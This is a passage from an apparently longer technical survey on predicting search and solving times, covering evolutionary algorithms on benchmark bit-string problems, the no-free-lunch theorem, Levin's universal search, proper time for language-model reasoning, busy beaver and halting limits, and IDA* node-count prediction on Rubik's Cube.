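The remaining error shrinks towards zero as n grows. For n = 100, the first term alone gives 1,252 steps, 17% too many, and all four terms together give 1,069. Correcting the last wrong bit takes 270 steps on average, about a quarter of the total. Even for this problem, the theory took decades to develop. The earliest analysis, from 1992, gave the growth rate n log n, but according to *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021), nobody proved a lower bound with the correct constant e until 2010.

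Apart from the solution, neither OneMax nor LeadingOnes has a local peak, a string from which every single flip lowers the score. Mühlenbein claimed in 1992 that the (1+1) EA solves all problems without other local peaks in a time that grows as n log n. LeadingOnes was the first counterexample, because its bits have to be corrected in a fixed order. With 50 wrong bits, 50 different single flips raise the score on OneMax, but only one does on LeadingOnes.

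On Jump, the EA climbs as it would on OneMax until k 0s remain. It then rejects every copy with fewer 0s unless exactly those k bits have flipped. That flip has probability (1/n)ᵏ(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the average wait is about e·nᵏ steps. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) proves bounds that put the average between 2.651 and 2.653 million steps for n = 100 and k = 3. The EA spends almost all of those steps at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by one bit, to k = 4, raises the average to about 262 million steps.

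On Needle, every copy scores the same as the original until the solution turns up, so the EA accepts them all and wanders at random. The exact formula in Doerr and Kelley's paper gives 2.0 × 10³⁰ steps for n = 100. Random guessing would be faster, taking 1.27 × 10³⁰ guesses on average, or half that without repeats. The EA is slower mainly because about 37% of its copies have no flipped bits and only test the same string again.

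A misleading score is worse than no score. Suppose the score rises with the number of 0s, except that the string of all 1s still scores highest. The EA will almost certainly reach the string of all 0s, and from there it has to flip all 100 bits at once, which takes 10²⁰⁰ steps on average. Doerr and colleagues cite nⁿ as the highest growth rate possible for the (1+1) EA on problems with one best string. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) cites a proof that OneMax is the easiest of these problems. So if we know only that a problem has 100 bits and one best string, the EA's average time could be anywhere from about a thousand steps to roughly 10²⁰⁰.

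An average also predicts single runs better on some problems than on others. For LeadingOnes with n = 100, the standard deviation is about 1,540 steps, or 18% of the average. For OneMax it is about a third of the average, and *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) derives the whole distribution of run times for long strings. On Jump and Needle, the algorithm spends nearly all its time waiting for one rare event. Run times therefore follow an almost exponential distribution, like the times between Bitcoin blocks, with a standard deviation about as large as the average.

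### The same problems with other methods

The table does not rank the problems themselves. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) points out that a single problem instance has no running time until someone applies a solver to it, and that for any instance there is an algorithm that stores the answer and returns it immediately.

Smaller changes to the algorithm also affect the time. If the EA flips each bit with probability 3/100 instead of 1/100, the bounds that Doerr and colleagues proved put Jump with a gap of 3 at 711,000 to 716,000 steps, a little over a quarter of the original time. The best rate is k/n, so you need to know the width of the gap to choose it. For wide gaps, even a small relative error in the rate makes the EA much slower. Doerr and colleagues therefore suggest drawing a new rate at random for each copy, from a distribution in which high rates are fairly common. In their experiments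 with a gap of 8, this was at least 2,000 times as fast as the standard rate on strings of 20 to 150 bits. Algorithms that combine parts of several strings can be even faster. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) mentions one that, with the right settings, reduces the exponent from k to roughly half of k.

Changing the search method can even reverse which of two problems takes longer. The (1+1) EA takes eight times as long on LeadingOnes as on OneMax. Suppose instead that a searcher knows the scoring rule but not the target string. On LeadingOnes, a score of i means that bit i + 1 is wrong, so the searcher flips that bit and tests again. A random string has 50 wrong bits on average, so this takes an average of 51 tests, including the first. On OneMax, the searcher can flip each bit in turn and keep the changes that raise the score, which takes about 100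 tests, or twice as many.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these calculations begin with a known scoring rule. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked what can be said about a search method when nothing is known about the problem. Their setting has a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score. A search method, a, chooses an untested candidate on the basis of the candidates and scores it has already seen. After m tests it has produced an ordered list of m scores, d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, the theorem states that

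Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible function f. In other words, if all functions are equally likely, every method has the same chance of producing any given list of scores. Any measure of performance that depends only on those scores therefore has the same average for every method. A method that climbs towards high scores finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that heads for low scores.

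To see why, suppose there are four candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible functions. If a test shows that the first candidate scores 1, eight functions remain. Each of the other three candidates scores 1 in four of these and 0 in the other four. The test gives no information about the untested candidates, so no rule for choosing the next one can be better than another.

The theorem still allows one kind of prediction. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) cites a formula for the average number of tests needed when every rearrangement of the scores among the candidates is equally likely. With N candidates and one maximum, the average is (N + 1)/2 for any method that never repeats a test. For strings of 100 bits, that is 6.3 × 10²⁹. If the OneMax scores were shuffled at random among the strings, this would be the correct forecast for the hill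 climber and any other such method. The theorem rules out predicting fewer tests from the quality of the method alone, with no assumptions about the problem.

The usual reply, which Wolpert and Macready accept, is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions. Almost all of those functions are too complex for anyone to write down. Listing a 0 or 1 for every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, while a rule such as OneMax takes a line. But a short description doesn't make a problem easy. Needle is as hard as the shuffled problem, though it takes only about 100 bits to specify, enough to give the position of the solution.

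The reply therefore removes the theorem's main assumption but doesn't give a solving time. Wolpert and Macready add that for a problem's structure to help, it "must be known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm". The theorem is also limited because it counts distinct tests, not clock time, and doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which discard whole groups of candidates after examining a partial solution.

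### Measuring difficulty before the search

Forecasters who don't know what kind of landscape they face (the search space together with the candidates' scores and the moves between them) have no general measure that quickly predicts solving time from a problem's description. *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (He, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) proves that no such measure can exist, even an approximate one, unless certain widely held assumptions about computation are wrong. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

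For example, suppose a string scores 1 if it makes a logical formula true and 0 if it doesn't. If no string makes the formula true, all strings share the highest score and the EA finishes immediately. If exactly one string does, the problem is Needle, which takes about 10³⁰ steps with 100 variables. Even a very rough measure could distinguish these two cases, and so reveal whether the formula can be true. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can do this for every formula. The result does not exclude a quickly computable measure for a narrower class of problems, such as the four-term formula for problems known to be OneMax with a hidden target.

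Researchers have meanwhile looked for measures that work often enough to be useful. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) lists some of the earliest: the number of local peaks, the ruggedness of the landscape, and the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance from the best solution. That correlation is perfect on OneMax and almost zero on Needle, but it can't be used to predict performance in advance because calculating it requires knowing the best solution. Researchers now commonly calculate dozens of features from a sample of candidates and their scores, and train a statistical model to predict performance from those features.

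Samples can miss the part of a problem that determines how long it takes to solve. A random string of 100 bits has a chance of about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ of falling in the gap of Jump with k = 3, so samples of 10,000 strings from Jump and OneMax would look the same, apart from a constant difference in score that researchers usually remove by rescaling. No feature calculated from such samples could separate the two problems, although the EA takes about 2,500 times as long on Jump as on OneMax.

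Recent tests have also found more ordinary failures. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict how likely one search method was to beat another on standard test problems with ten variables. Both methods use only the order of the scores, as the (1+1) EA does, so squaring every score would not alter a run of OneMax. When the researchers stretched the scores without changing their order, the methods performed exactly as before, but the model's R², the share of the variation it explained, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. The model had relied on details of the scores that didn't affect the search. When the researchers calculated the model's inputs from the ranks of the scores instead, R² was 0.66 both before and after the stretching.

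Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, tested whether such models work on new kinds of problem. They used two artificial benchmarks and two practical sets, on robot movements and drone routes. On problems with six variables, a model trained on one set and tested on another usually did no better than a baseline that always predicted the training average. However, a model trained on an artificial benchmark did much better than the baseline on the drone routes. A model trained on all four sets together also beat the baseline, but it had already seen problems of each kind.

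Tanaka and colleagues predicted which method would win, and Cenikj and colleagues predicted how good a solution each method would reach with a fixed number of tests, but neither study predicted solving time. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) came closer to that question by using features that describe how local peaks connect. On problems with five or ten variables, few of these features correlated clearly with performance, and the paper suggests that they may miss what determines how fast a method converges.

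The best recent result for predicting actual running time comes from Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness*. They predicted how long it takes to find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. They used 3,287 networks from three collections and features that are quick to calculate, such as the number of connections. Their best model of computation time reached an R² of 0.991. This is a strong result for new networks from the same collections, but the model, like those of Hutter and colleagues, depends on many timed runs of similar problems.

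The structure of the scoring rule can also guarantee a limit on the number of flips, without sampling or past runs. In *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, Kaznatcheev (2026) proved that a climber that always flips the single bit that raises the score most reaches a local peak within 2²ᵏ(n − k + 1) flips. Here k is the smallest number of bits one has to fix so that each remaining bit affects the score independently of the others. Some other measures of structure give no such guarantee. For example, treewidth, which describes how close a network of interactions is to a tree, can be as low as 3 on landscapes where every climb from some starting point is exponentially long.

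On OneMax the bits never interact, so k is 0 and the bound for n = 100 is 101 flips, very close to the true maximum of 100. The bound limits only the time to reach a local peak, and on Jump this climber normally stops at one on the edge of the gap and never reaches the solution. The bound can also be far too high. On LeadingOnes one has to fix 99 of the 100 bits, which gives a bound of about 8 × 10⁵⁹ flips, although the climber never needs more than 100.

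## Universal search: a time bound that depends on the unknown solution

Kaznatcheev's bound is useful only to someone who knows how the bits of a problem interact. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), by the mathematician Leonid Levin, describes a search method whose time bound requires no such knowledge, only a verifier. (He is not the Levin who helped define the efficiency score K.) The paper is only two pages long, and later writers filled in the details.

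The method searches through programs instead of candidate solutions. A program is a string of bits that tells a fixed computer what to do. The steps below follow the version in Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003):

1. Set a time limit, T, to one step.
2. Give every program of L bits a share of 2⁻ᴸ × T steps, which has to cover both running it and checking its output. Skip programs whose share is less than one step.
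3. If the verifier accepts an output, stop.
4. Otherwise double T and return to step 2.

A ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. Programs that would run forever don't block the search, because each runs only for its share of the time.

The shares must not add up to more than one, and they won't if no program is the beginning of another. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

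The time bound is easiest to derive for a version that runs all the programs side by side, each with its fixed share. Suppose that a program A, which is L bits long, solves the problem in time T_A, including the check. By the time the whole search has run for 2ᴸ × T_A, A has had all the time it needs. Another program may have succeeded earlier, but the search can't last longer. If T_U is the time that universal search takes, then

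T_U ≤ 2ᴸ · T_A

A 3-bit program that needs 10 steps gets an eighth of the time, so the search ends within 80 steps. The version with doubling has a bound only a few times larger and needs far less memory.

### A twelve-character program

The bound grows very quickly with the length of the solver. The table shows it for solvers that need one second.

| Length of solver | Upper bound on universal search |
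|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | about 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | about 37 billion years |
| 100 bits | about 4 × 10²² years |

One hundred bits is about as much as twelve typed characters, and hardly any useful program is that short.

Theorists value the result because the factor 2ᴸ stays the same however large the problem gets. If A's time grows as the square of the problem's size, so does the bound on universal search. But the factor can be so large that this makes no practical difference, and Schmidhuber remarks that one may view such results as "academic exercises". Marcus Hutter (not the Hutter who predicted running times from past runs) later found a method that brings the factor as close to 1 as one likes. According to Schmidhuber, that method must first search for proofs that programs are correct and fast, which adds a fixed but possibly huge amount of time.

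A forecaster can calculate the bound only by knowing the length and speed of a program that solves the problem. Even without knowing either, a forecaster can use a failed search to rule out short, fast programs. If universal search runs programs side by side for 2²⁴ seconds (194 days) and finds no solution, then no program of 24 bits or fewer solves the problem within a second.

### Conceptual jump size

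Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic probability theory, had used a similar quantity before he met Levin. He divided the time needed to test a solution by the probability that the machine assigns to it, and called the result "conceptual jump size". For a machine with no experience, that probability is about 2⁻ᴸ, which gives Levin's bound again. In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff quotes his recollection that he had treated the ratio as a rough estimate of how long a search would take. He had no proof that any search could achieve it until Levin's method supplied one.

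Solomonoff wanted to use the ratio for teaching. *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a trainer who gives a machine a series of problems, each a little harder than the last. The trainer knows a solution to each one and can therefore calculate the longest time the machine will need. If the jump is too large, the trainer adds an easier problem in between. The trainer can work out this time limit before the machine starts, but it is not an advance prediction in the sense used here, because the calculation requires a known solution.

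After each success, the machine shortens its code for whatever worked. A routine that appears in many solutions gets a short name, so programs that use it become shorter and more probable. In Solomonoff's example, testing a solution takes a microsecond and its probability is 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes more than 300 years. If experience halves the length of the solution's code, its probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds.

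The forecast in this example is very sensitive to the assumed compression factor. Solomonoff guessed that a good compression program would shorten such code by a factor of more than two, perhaps as much as three. With a factor of three, the search takes about a fifth of a second, which is more than 400 times faster than with a factor of two. Nobody can measure the right factor before the solution has been found.

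Reusing old solutions does work on suitable problems. Schmidhuber's program OOPS first learned to write strings of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then reused parts of that solution to search for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Within a few more days it found a program that works for any number of discs. The experiments went up to 30 discs, which take more than a billion moves. The search was feasible because the solution program is short and Schmidhuber had chosen a helpful first task and a suitable programming language.

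In Grace Solomonoff's notes, Alex Solomonoff objects that a series of training problems can teach a machine what its trainer already knows, but doesn't explain how the machine would learn what nobody knows. He suggested running short searches on all available data and building a training series from the few regularities they found. He expected this to be very slow.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, bases a general measure of difficulty on Levin's search. He defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and verify a good enough method for it. This lets researchers compare tasks without first testing people or animals on them. He considers tasks with many possible questions, because the measure fails for a single fixed question, where the easiest method is to store the answer. Like Levin's bound, the measure can't be calculated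 without a good method or a search that finds one.

### Proper time

A language model doesn't pick a program and run it. It writes a chain of reasoning one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token has a probability that depends on the text before it. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, adapted Levin's theory to this kind of search. They treat each possible chain of reasoning as a path, and define the proper time of a solution as

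τ = length of the path / probability of the path

If several paths reach the solution, τ is the smallest of these ratios.

They divide by the probability of success because a lucky guess can make a search look faster than it is. Suppose a machine is searching for one correct string among the 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits. It could guess the first 10 bits at random and then try all 1,024 ways to complete them. A successful run takes only about a thousand tests, but only one run in 1,024 starts with the right guess, so the number of tests divided by the probability of success is still about a million.

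Levin tree search achieves the proper time τ, up to a factor of two. It keeps many unfinished paths and always extends the one with the smallest ratio of length to probability. When it reaches the solution, every path it has explored has a ratio of at most τ, so each path's length is at most τ times its probability. The probabilities of separate paths add up to at most one, so the total length explored is at most τ. The factor of two allows for paths that the method has generated but not yet extended.

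Letting the model finish each attempt before starting the next can be much worse on average. Suppose that 99% of attempts succeed after 100 steps. Of the remaining 1%, half take 200 steps, a quarter take 400, an eighth take 800 and so on without end. Each of these groups adds one step to the average, because its attempts take twice as long as those in the previous group but are half as common. With infinitely many groups, the average is infinite, although the proper time is only 101 steps. Achille and Soatto use an example of this kind to argue that an agent should not run every attempt to its end. In this example, a cut-off easily solves the problem. If every attempt stops after at most a million steps, the average length is about 113 steps.

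### Information as speed-up

Training changes the probabilities of paths. If it raises the probability of a solution path from 2⁻⁶⁰ to 2⁻⁵⁰ and leaves the path's length unchanged, the proper time falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Achille and Soatto describe those ten bits as information that the training data share with the solution. Their theorem is

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution path and D is the data. For an ideal learner, I(h : D) is K(h) − K(h|D). K(h), the Kolmogorov complexity of h, is the length of the shortest program that prints h, and K(h|D) is the length of the shortest program that prints h with access to D.

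This theorem fills the gap that made Lutati's lower bound for factoring zero. Experience can contain information about the path that leads to the factors, and the theorem relates that information to the time saved.

However, the theorem doesn't give the saving in advance. Achille and Soatto note that it follows from simple algebra, because they define the shared information as the number of bits by which the data shorten the code for h. Calculating that number requires h. The same difficulty arises with the hints they discuss. Ten bits of useful advice in a prompt cut the time about a thousandfold, but knowing that all ten bits are useful requires comparing them with a solution.

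To say something about solutions they don't have, Achille and Soatto make an assumption about data in general. If a simple process generated both the training data and the new problems, the data could teach a model nothing beyond that process, and the speed-up would have a fixed limit. They therefore assume a version of Hilberg's law, an observation about human writing. It holds that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text, each n tokens long, grows in proportion to nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1. For natural language β is about 0.8. For a solution of T tokens and n tokens of training data, where n is much larger than T, they obtain

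log₂(speed-up) = Tᵝ − βT/n¹⁻ᵝ

For T = 10,000 and β = 0.8, the first term is about 1,585 bits, which is the most that training can provide. The formula gives 785 bits with 100,000 training tokens and about 1,565 with ten trillion. This may explain why more data keeps helping and why long solutions benefit most.

The formula is extremely fragile as a forecast of solving time, because these numbers are exponents. An error of 1% in 1,585 bits changes the speed-up by a factor of about 60,000. Under Hilberg's law, the shared information is only proportional to nᵝ, and the formula assumes that the unknown constant is 1. A user also needs to know how long the solution is and how long the search would take without training. The derivation treats a solution as a continuation of the training text, but the two researchers acknowledge that difficult questions may depend on facts that rarely appear in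 that text.

### One path among many

Proper time can vastly overestimate how long a real language model takes to solve a problem. Suppose a model writes a correct solution of 1,000 tokens, each of which had a probability of 0.9. The probability of that exact text is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the path's ratio of length to probability is about 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ tokens. But if the model solves the problem on half of its attempts, it needs only about 2,000 tokens on average. The calculation includes only one path, but a vast number of others would also succeed, including some that differ only in using "therefore" instead of "so".

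The speed-up theorem has the same weakness when applied to a single path. If further training raised the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.95, the formula would give a speed-up of about 3 × 10²³. But the model already succeeds on half of its attempts, so the real saving could not exceed a factor of two as long as solutions still took 1,000 tokens.

Achille and Soatto give a better measure for problems with many successful paths. Let F(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds within t steps. An agent that abandons each attempt after t steps and starts again needs 1/F(t) attempts on average, so its work is about t/F(t). The measure is the smallest value of this ratio over all cut-offs t. Suppose that 20% of attempts succeed within 1,000 tokens, 50% within 4,000 and 60% within 16,000. The ratios are 5,000, 8,000 and about 26,700, so of these three cut-offs the shortest is best. (Standard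 restart schedules come fairly close to the best cut-off without knowing it.)

The obvious way to estimate the success curve F is from a record of many attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, however, the record gives only a lower limit on the time needed. After 1,000 failed attempts of 1,000 tokens each, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so repeated attempts of this kind probably need more than 330,000 tokens on average to solve the problem. They could need any amount more, or never succeed.

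### What no program can calculate

Universal search ends if some program can solve the problem, but it runs for ever if there is no solution. No computable rule for when to give up works for every problem. For example, a searcher could look for the step at which a given program stops by trying step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on, with a verifier that checks each answer by running the program that far. If a rule could calculate how long this searcher might need, anyone could wait that long and, if the search had found nothing, conclude that the program never stops. Deciding whether a program ever stops is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it for all programs. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite.

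Many mathematical questions have this form. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so it runs for ever if and only if the conjecture is true. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, cite a 3,484-bit version of this program. The corresponding program for the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote, is 7,780 bits long.

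Proofs have no computable length limit either. Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, points out that with such a limit, a computer could decide whether any formula has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that length. In any system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide this for every formula. So for any computable limit, such as 2ⁿ symbols for a theorem of n symbols, some theorem has no proof that short. The length of a conjecture therefore gives no guaranteed limit on the time needed to prove it.

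The busy beaver problem shows how long a very simple program can run before it stops. It concerns Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. The proof required deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and a proof-checking program, Coq, verified the result.

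Nobody could have extrapolated that number from the first four. The sixth value is far larger. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists it as unsolved, with a lower bound from June 2025 of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. That number is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. Yet specifying a five-state machine takes only about 45 bits, and specifying a six-state one takes about 56.

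S(n) eventually outgrows every computable function, since otherwise one could solve the halting problem by calculating a time limit for each machine and running it that long. Once machines have enough states, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't settle whether some of them halt. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, gave 549 states as the apparent record for the smallest such machine known.

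Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for a related reason. If a program could calculate K, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But that longer program would still be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints a string is still an upper limit on the string's K. But no general method can confirm that a program is the shortest, so none can calculate the shared information in Achille and Soatto's theorem for an ideal learner.

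Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is enormously faster on all but finitely many inputs. The second program's time can be as small as the logarithm of the first's, so that a million steps become about twenty, and a third program is faster still, without end. The problems in Blum's proof are artificial. Levin's search also rules out such large gains wherever solutions are quick to check, because no program A can be faster than universal search by more than the fixed factor 2ᴸ.

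### "Stop quickly or never halt"

Most programs that stop do so far sooner than busy beavers. Zenil examined all 7,529,536 Turing machines with three states. Of the 2,146,912 that stop, half do so at the first step and over 95% within four steps. He then gave small formulas to an automatic theorem prover, and most of the proofs it produced also came quickly. He suggests that such statistics could help people decide how long to let a theorem prover run.

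A theorem by Calude and Stay seems to justify this, but its conclusion is little more than a restatement of its assumption. The theorem is that, for any k, one can calculate a time after which a program that is still running has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever stopping. It assumes that stopping times follow a computable probability distribution chosen beforehand, which Calude and Stay describe as crucial. Under any such distribution very long times are rare, and the proof adds up the small probabilities that remain.

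They justify the assumption by arguing that a program of N bits that has run for much more than 2²ᴺ steps can stop only at times with unusually short descriptions, and that such times become ever rarer among larger numbers. This is correct but doesn't make a late stop improbable, because powers of two also become ever rarer and a program can easily stop at one.

Counting programs directly gives a less comforting result, because the share that stop late never shrinks to zero as programs get longer. Suppose a computer accepts any string of bits as a program, and programs of N bits are given any computable cut-off. A programmer can write an opening of c bits that makes the computer calculate the cut-off, run past it and then stop, whatever bits follow. At least one program in 2ᶜ starts with this opening, however large N is. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*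 (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) describes the share of programs that take a long time to stop in terms of the busy beaver function, which is uncomputable.

Statistics from small machines can mislead in the same way. Among Zenil's three-state machines, the number that stop roughly halves with each further step. If that held for the roughly 27 trillion five-state machines, we would expect none to stop after 60 steps, but the slowest that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

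The waiting times are also impractically long. For the Goldbach program, 2²ᴺ steps is more than 10²⁰⁹⁷. Calude and Stay consider such computations hopeless for most interesting conjectures. They add that the waiting time depends on the choice of computer, since one could build a computer that runs the test for a given conjecture when given a single bit.

### Where prediction remains possible

These theorems show that no single method can give a correct time limit for every problem. They don't apply when the search space is finite and the verifier always finishes, because trying every candidate then takes a known number of tests. Factoring, decryption, the bit-string problems and the search for a proof of at most a million symbols all meet these conditions. However, the guaranteed limit for these problems may be too high to be useful.

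A restricted class of problems can be solved completely even when no general method exists. Blanchard and colleagues settled every five-state machine with arguments that covered many machines at a time, although no single procedure can do this for every number of states. The theorems also allow forecasts that are usually right but not guaranteed, such as those Hutter and colleagues based on timed runs of similar problems.

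## Rubik's Cube: search effort predicted to within about one per cent

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, far too many to try one by one. But its rules are simple enough to calculate how many sequences of moves exist, and a sample of positions shows how many of those sequences a good search can skip. In 2001 Richard Korf, Michael Reid and Stefan Edelkamp published a formula that uses both to predict how much work a search will take.

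A move turns one face by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives 18 possible first moves. The possible sequences of moves form a tree. The starting position is the root (level 0), the positions after one move are the nodes at level 1, and so on. If several sequences reach the same position, that position appears at several nodes.

The branching factor is the average number of nodes that follow each node deep in the tree. It is less than 18 because turning the same face twice in a row is pointless, which leaves 15 moves. Turns of opposite faces also give the same result in either order, so a program can leave out one of the orders. Edelkamp and Korf (1998), in *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces*, call one face of each opposite pair "first" and the other "second", and forbid turning a first face straight after its partner. After a first face, 15 moves remain, 6 of them turns of first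 faces. After a second face, 12 remain, again including 6 turns of first faces. If a constant share f of the nodes at each level comes from turning a first face, then

f = 6 / [15f + 12(1 − f)]

so f is √6 − 2, or about 0.449. The branching factor is 15f + 12(1 − f), or about 13.35.

### Searching with a lower bound

A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a position is from the solution. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) takes this estimate from tables called pattern databases. One table covers only the eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 arrangements. A program works backwards from the solved cube and records the fewest moves that solve each arrangement. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so the recorded number is never more than the true distance, a property called admissibility. Korf made similar tables for two groups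 of six edge pieces and used the largest of the three values. All three tables took about an hour to make and filled 82 megabytes.

Korf's search method was IDA* (iterative-deepening A-star), which works as follows:

1. Set a limit, d, equal to the starting position's heuristic value.
2. Follow each sequence of moves in turn. At a node i moves from the start with heuristic value h, continue only if i + h is at most d.
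3. If this leads to the solved cube, stop. No shorter solution exists.
4. Otherwise raise d, normally by one move, and start again from the root.

With a limit of 17, for example, the search abandons a position that is ten moves from the start and has a heuristic value of 8, because any solution through it has at least 18 moves. If the search continues from a node, it expands that node, generating the positions one move further on. Starting again from the root wastes little time, because each search is about 13 times as large as the one before. Korf used this method to find the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, apparently the first time anyone had done so.

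### Counting the nodes

Korf first tried to estimate the search effort from the average heuristic value, about 9. If every position had that value, a search to depth 17 would cover as many nodes as an unguided search to depth 8, or 1.37 billion. The real number was almost ninety times as high. The estimate was too low because the search drops positions with high values and continues from those with low values, so low values are far more common in the search than in a random sample.

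The 2001 formula uses the whole distribution of values instead:

N(d) = Σ Nᵢ × P(d − i), for i = 0 to d

Here Nᵢ is the number of nodes at level i of the full tree, and P(x) is the share of nodes with a heuristic value of x or less. The search expands a node at level i if its value is at most d − i, so each product is the number of nodes expanded at one level. Suppose a small tree has 1, 3, 9 and 27 nodes at its four levels, and the shares expanded are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/9. A search to depth 3 then expands 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 of the 40 nodes.

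This count is correct only if the search reaches every node that qualifies. It does if the heuristic is consistent, which on the cube means that one move never changes its value by more than 1. Then i + h cannot decrease along a branch, so all the nodes above a qualifying node qualify too.

_Predicting the Performance of IDA* using Conditional Distributions_ (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the original test. For a search to depth 17, the formula predicted 114.10 billion nodes. The actual average over random starting positions was 114.77 billion, a difference of 0.6%. The error was below 1% at every depth from 10 to 17.

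The cube suits the formula unusually well because applying the same moves to every possible position produces each position exactly once. On average over random starts, the heuristic values at every level therefore have the same distribution as the values of all positions. The remaining error comes from the limited number of starts and from the estimate of P, for which Korf, Reid and Edelkamp assumed that the values in the three tables were independent.

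### Single positions and inconsistent heuristics

The formula is less accurate for a single starting position. Zahavi and colleagues tested two positions, both 17 moves from the solution. From the first, which had a heuristic value of only 6, a complete search to depth 17 expanded 258 billion nodes, about 2.3 times the prediction. From the second, which had the highest possible value, 11, the search expanded 104 billion, and the prediction was 10% too high. Neighbouring positions have similar values, so a low starting value lets more branches survive near the root. This effect fades with depth. At depth 10, the search from the first position expanded 35 times as many nodes as predicted.

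Most random cubes are less extreme. In Korf's 1997 experiment, six complete searches to depth 17 differed in size by only about 10%, whereas solving times for random logic puzzles can vary enormously.

The formula's errors are larger when the heuristic is inconsistent. The cube has 24 symmetries, and each gives another way to look up a position in the same table. If a program picks one at random for each node, the value can jump by several moves between neighbours. For a search to depth 13 with a single table for six edge pieces, the formula predicted 108.9 million expanded nodes with either the ordinary or the random lookup, because both have the same distribution of values. The actual number was 110.1 million with the ordinary lookup, but only 10.9 million on average with the random one. The formula overestimates the second figure because it counts every node that qualifies, even if the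 search has already abandoned a node above it. In a test on the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, the prediction was up to 8,200 times too high when the program alternated between two tables.

To repair the formula, Zahavi and colleagues replaced P with p(v | u), the probability that a child of a node with value u has value v. With the ordinary lookup, for example, the children of a node with value 8 have values of 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities of 0.21, 0.70 and 0.09. The expected number of nodes with value v at level i is

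Nᵢ(v) = Σ Nᵢ₋₁(u) × b × p(v | u), for u = 0 to d − (i − 1)

where b is the branching factor. The calculation starts with one node that has the starting position's value, works down level by level, and adds up the nodes that qualify. Each step includes only parents that the search expands, so nothing below an abandoned node counts. A more accurate version also uses the grandparent's value. The researchers estimated the probabilities from a billion sampled positions, and the table gives their results for this version.

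| Starting positions | Lookup | Depth | Actual nodes (millions) | 2001 formula | Conditional formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 13 | 110.1 | 108.9 | 109.1 |
| Random | Random symmetry | 13 | 10.91 | 108.9 | 10.88 |
| Heuristic value of 5 | Ordinary | 12 | 30.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| Heuristic value of 9 | Ordinary | 12 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

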